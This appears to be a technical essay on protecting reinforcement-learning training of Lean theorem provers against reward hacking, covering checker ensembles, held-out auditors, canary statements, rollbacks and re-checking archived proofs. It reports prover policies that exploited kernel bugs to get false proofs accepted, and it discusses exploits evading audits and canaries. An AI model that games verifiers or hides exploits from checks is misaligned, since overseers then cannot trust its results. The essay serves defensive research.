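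1. Trusted code compares each submission's statement, definitions and axioms with a fixed reference. A mismatch earns nothing.
2. At least two kernels form the reward, and both must accept. One of them should be a verified checker if possible.
3. Another checker audits a random sample of rewarded proofs, and every rewarded proof of a theorem that the policy had never solved before. Its verdicts go to people and not to the training program.
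4. Canary statements, which the developer knows to be false, run alongside the ordinary ones without contributing to updates.
5. One last checker stays unused until training is over. The developer runs it once on the final model's proofs and publishes the result, whatever it is.

The reward should use a verified checker because, if its guarantee holds, no amount of training will produce a proof that violates the logic and still passes. The auditing checker should fail on different proofs from the reward checker, so lean4lean is a poor auditor of the official kernel. Each time the developer patches something in response to an audit, the auditing checker slightly influences training, so the last checker has to stay unused during training.

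Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend making verification in the reward as strict as possible. This is clearly right for checks on statements and axioms, which take little compute and block common exploits. But if the developer also put every available kernel in the reward, none would be left to audit the result.

### When checkers disagree

Most disagreements between checkers will not be exploits, and some will occur only because a checker ran out of resources. According to Lean Kernel Arena, Nanoda has a built-in limit of 16 MiB per checking thread on memory for nested calls, which the Arena raises to 256 MiB because some tests need more. Before Lean 4.33.0 (2026), the official kernel gave up at a depth that varied between computers, so a proof could pass on one machine and fail on another. The limit now depends only on a setting, so such failures are reproducible. A developer should therefore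 rerun a disputed proof with higher limits, and record whether the checker found a particular step invalid or just ran out of resources.

If the disagreement persists, someone has to reduce it to a small case. A program can do much of this by deleting declarations one at a time and undoing any deletion that makes the checkers agree. In the Collatz case, the disproof had been public for three days before Kiran Gopinathan reduced it, and the fix then took only an hour. If nobody can derive `False` from the reduced case, it may be a harmless corner case or a bug in the checker that rejected it. Until the checkers' maintainers settle the question, the developer can leave the affected proofs out of the training updates.

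After a patch, the developer should run the new versions of the checkers on every proof that has already earned reward. This requires an archive of those proofs, with the training step and the versions of Lean and Mathlib for each. The re-check finds the step at which the exploit first earned reward, long before the exploit was visible in the pass rate. An exploit that starts at one attempt in a million and doubles with every update needs about 13 updates to reach 1% of attempts, where someone might notice it.

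The developer can then roll the model back to a checkpoint from before that step. LongCat's team probably didn't go back far enough. Rolling back wastes the computing time spent since the checkpoint, so it may not be worthwhile if the exploit earned reward only once or twice. The developer can test whether the model has learned the exploit by running the current model and the old checkpoint on the same hard statements, with the unpatched checkers in a sandbox, and comparing how often each produces the exploit. If the current model produces it much more often, the model has learned the exploit and the developer should roll it back.

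### Whether patching selects for hidden exploits

Training reinforces whatever the ensemble accepts, so after a patch it reinforces the exploits that the patch missed. Whether this is worse than before depends mainly on how far the developer rolls back the policy. Suppose a policy starts with an honest proof in one attempt in 10,000, a known exploit in one in a million and an unknown exploit in one in a billion. If the developer patches the known bug and rolls back to the start, about one in 100,000 accepted proofs will use the unknown exploit, the same share as if the patch had been there all along.

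Suppose the developer patches the bug but keeps the trained model. Reward for the known exploit may have taught the policy a broader habit, such as declaring strange inductive types. If that habit has made the unknown exploit 10,000 times more common, about one in eleven accepted proofs will use it. Nobody has measured how much rewarding one kernel exploit raises the chance of another. LongCat's policy used nine different tricks, which may mean that rewarding one kind of cheating encourages others, but the policy may also have found each trick separately.

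One advantage of patching over restarting is that each patch removes exploits from the shared set. The worst response to an alarm is to discard the model without finding out what it did. The bug then stays in the checker, and the developer keeps restarting until training produces a model whose exploit nobody notices.

### Canary statements

Canary statements can reveal even an exploit that fools every checker, including the ones held out.

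Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at each of 1,000 false statements and the ensemble accepts none. If every attempt has the same probability $e$ of being an accepted exploit, the chance of this result is $(1-e)^N$, with $N = 10^6$. The largest $e$ that would still produce it 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-e)^{N} = 0.05, \qquad e \approx \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N} = 3 \times 10^{-6}.$$

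With 95% confidence, then, the exploit rate is below about three in a million. Across a billion training samples, that still allows up to about 3,000 exploits. To limit the expected number to one, the developer would need three billion canary attempts, three times the number of training samples.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but they aren't if an exploit works only on certain statements, as DeepSeek's `apply?` exploit did. A thousand attempts at one unsuitable statement may then reveal no more than a single attempt. In that case the 1,000 statements count as only 1,000 trials, and up to 0.3% of statements of the same kind could be open to the exploit, or up to 300 in a training set of 100,000.

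The calculation also assumes a fixed policy, but training changes the policy with every update. Small, frequent tests are therefore better than one large test. If an exploit has spread to one attempt in 1,000, about 3,000 canary attempts are enough to detect it with 95% confidence. Running that many at each checkpoint adds negligible compute to a run with 102 million attempts.

Finally, the policy has to behave the same way on canaries as on other statements. Rute doubted that a language model would try to prove something blatantly false. If a model uses an exploit 100 times less often on canaries than on ordinary hard theorems, the bound for ordinary theorems rises to three in 10,000, or up to 300,000 exploits in a billion samples. Canaries should therefore look like true theorems, for instance a known theorem with one hypothesis missing or a slightly wrong constant.

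A subtly altered statement may still be true under Lean's conventions, so the developer should prove the negation of each canary and run that proof through all the checkers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found ready-made canaries in public benchmarks, where their tools reported 79 counterexamples. They also gave two provers 20 flawed statements that had no valid proof. Neither prover solved any of them, but after the statements were corrected, one solved three and the other solved two. This is mildly reassuring, but a sample of 20 can't rule out an exploit that works on up to 14% of similar statements.

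GasStationManager suggested another version, which puts both a statement and its negation in the training set. One of the two must be false, so if the ensemble accepts proofs of both, it has accepted a proof of a false statement. The developer doesn't need to know which is false, and neither looks like a trap. The method works best when the policy can prove the true statement without an exploit. Otherwise, the exploit has to succeed on both statements. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the policy makes 64 attempts at each statement, it will succeed on both for only about 0.4% of pairs.

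Canary attempts should stay out of the updates. Rewarding accepted canaries teaches the policy the exploit, while penalizing them may teach it to avoid exploits only on statements that look like canaries. GasStationManager worried that discarding models caught by canaries might also leave models that had "evolved" to avoid the traps, though he didn't know how realistic this was. This risk is small if the developer discards one or two models, but it grows with every restart.

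### What a submission may contain

Lean's guide to validating proofs classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", together with code that deliberately exploits bugs. For high-risk cases, such as prize competitions and "unaligned AI", the guide recommends Comparator with external checkers enabled. The developer of a training environment can restrict submissions further than Comparator does, because they decide what the policy may write.

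A parser can block metaprograms by accepting only listed commands and tactics, but it will also reject some legitimate proofs. GasStationManager found that 11 of Kimina-Prover's published solutions to miniF2F used `native_decide`, at least one of them harmlessly, to count a small set. Losing such proofs is acceptable because external checkers can't verify them.

The developer should also fix the statement in advance. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that models can write weak or vacuous specifications for programs, which are then easy to verify. If the developer leaves the proofs of other problems in the same file blank with `sorry`, Lean adds those theorems to the environment as if they were proved, and the policy can cite them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which states a theorem without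 making it available.

Once the proof is in an inert export file, the developer can also restrict what that file contains, for example by rejecting new inductive types, which most competition problems don't need. This rule would have stopped the Collatz exploit and the published exploits of the equality cache and the proposition bug, because each declared a specially built type. It would be too strict for research mathematics, where the goal is often to introduce new definitions.

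### Keeping every checker current

The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* concludes that users "need current versions of both" checkers, because the false Collatz disproof got past a week-old version of nanoda. The notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026) give the same advice.

Prover developers often stay on old versions of Lean. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* ran its experiments on Lean 4.15.0, although version 4.20.0 had fixed the `apply?` bug. Staying on an old version can make sense, because results remain comparable and an update can break proofs that used to compile. Lean 4.33.0, for example, changed a default setting in a way that can stop tactics from applying lemmas. Version 4.32.2 was easier to adopt, since it was a point release made to fix the kernel bug. But a newer version doesn't always include the fix. According to VulnCheck, the first release candidate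 of 4.33.0 still had the bug.

A developer who can't update Lean itself may still be able to update the re-checkers, because they read an exported file. This works less well for Lean4lean, which compares Lean's basic definitions with the ones it expects and so depends on the Lean version it was built against, as Lean Kernel Arena notes. The developer should also re-check the archive after every update. If a new version rejects a proof that the old one accepted, the developer has found either an incompatibility or an exploit that has already earned reward.

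### Choosing checkers at random

Instead of running every checker on each attempt, a developer could pick one at random. This sounds harder to exploit than a single fixed checker, because the policy can't know which checker it will face. But a policy makes millions of attempts, and training responds to the average reward. If an exploit passes $k$ of $n$ checkers, one random checker gives it an expected reward of $k/n$. If the developer draws $m$ different checkers and requires all of them to accept, the expected reward is

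$$\frac{\binom{k}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}},$$

which is zero when $k < m$. With five checkers, the rewards are as follows.

| Checkers that the exploit passes | One at random | Two at random | All five required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An exploit therefore gets at least as much reward on average under random choice as it does when all five checkers must accept. On a theorem that the policy can't prove honestly, even a 20% reward is enough to reinforce an exploit. Under random choice, a variant that passes two checkers also gets twice the average reward of one that passes a single checker, so training can improve an exploit step by step until it passes all five. Requiring all five removes these intermediate rewards.

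Requiring all five checkers to accept a proof also takes fewer checks than it might seem, because most attempts fail. If one attempt in ten passes the first checker and only those go on to the other four, each attempt needs at most 1.4 checks on average. Running one randomly chosen checker per attempt instead would save at most 0.4 of a check.

Randomness is more useful for audits. Suppose an exploit passes four of five reserve checkers. A fixed auditor that is one of those four will never catch it. If each audited proof goes to a random reserve checker, the chance that 20 audited uses of the exploit all pass is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%.

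### What developers already do

Most published training methods use one checker. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) rewards a proof for having the right format and compiling in Lean, and the outcome reward in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* also comes from Lean alone. Most of the other measures have only been proposed, or have been used only outside training.

| Measure | Documented use |
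|---|---|
| Strict check of the statement and its surroundings in the reward | LongCat-Flash-Prover, after its policy had cheated |
| Repair of the reward and return to an earlier checkpoint | LongCat-Flash-Prover |
| Fixed statement, axiom list and inert export | Comparator, according to Reservoir |
| Second kernel | Optional in Comparator; no known use in a training reward |
| Held-out audit | Axiom check in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, on a frozen model |
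| Regular strict checks to find faults in a fast training checker | Proposed by Rute in May 2025 |
| Canary statements | Proposed by GasStationManager; Rute believed that a competition for automated provers starts with a similar test |
| Re-check of all rewarded proofs after a kernel patch | No known use |
| Random choice of checkers | No known use |

Companies may do more than they publish. Of the measures that no one is known to use, re-checking rewarded proofs is probably the easiest to adopt, since it mainly requires keeping the proofs. A developer who hasn't kept them can't find out whether the policy has already earned reward by exploiting a newly reported kernel bug.
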